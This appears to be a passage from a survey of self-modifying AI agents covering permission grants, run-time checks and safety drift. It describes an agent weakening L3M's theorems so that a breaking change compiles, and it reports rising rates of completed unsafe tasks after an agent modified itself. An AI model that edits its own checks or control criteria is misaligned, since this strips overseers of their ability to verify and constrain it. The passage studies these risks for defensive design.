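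Writing typed code can improve or worsen an agent's performance. In Odersky and colleagues' customer-service tests, agents that wrote typed code did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better than agents that used ordinary tool calls. In similar tests by Zhao and colleagues, an agent using DeepSeek solved 76.0% of the tasks with typed code and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call these results "on par", but a 14-point gap is substantial.

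### Who may change a constraint

L3M lets an agent revise its tools freely because no revision can change its grant. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) follows the same principle but enforces it at run time. Agents write tools in TypeScript, and every request a tool makes to the system goes through the same permission checks as the agent's other actions. In scripted tests, the system recorded no unauthorised effects and no wrong refusals. Zhang doesn't claim to have proved that the tools can't escape.

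In *Exo* (2026), an agent may rewrite its tools and the procedures it uses to improve itself, but not the protected layer of the harness that preserves its history and controls when new code takes effect. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) states the general rule that "creating capabilities must not confer authority". It also notes the unsolved problem of how to withdraw permissions when the things they depend on change, such as when a website that was safe to contact when a person approved it later becomes unsafe.

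This rule still lets a model revise some of its own constraints. It can safely tighten them, as Progent allows without approval, although tighter constraints may block useful work. It can also propose looser ones if someone else decides whether to accept them. It should not control the grant, the software that checks its revisions or the criteria for judging them.

L3M's own source code shows why the criteria matter. If an agent tries to improve that code, a change that breaks a theorem won't compile, but the agent could weaken the theorem until the change does. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than the agent hold the theorems and tests, under a separate grant.

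An agent can become less safe even when its permissions are fixed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how something an agent once read can become evidence, then an instruction, then part of its regular workflow, and finally a reason to use a tool. Fixed permissions prevent this process from giving the agent new permissions, but not from changing how it uses the ones it has. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that one computer-operating agent completed 55.3% of unsafe tasks after it modified itself, up from 39.5% before. Whether an agent can stay safe through repeated revisions with no human input is still an open question.
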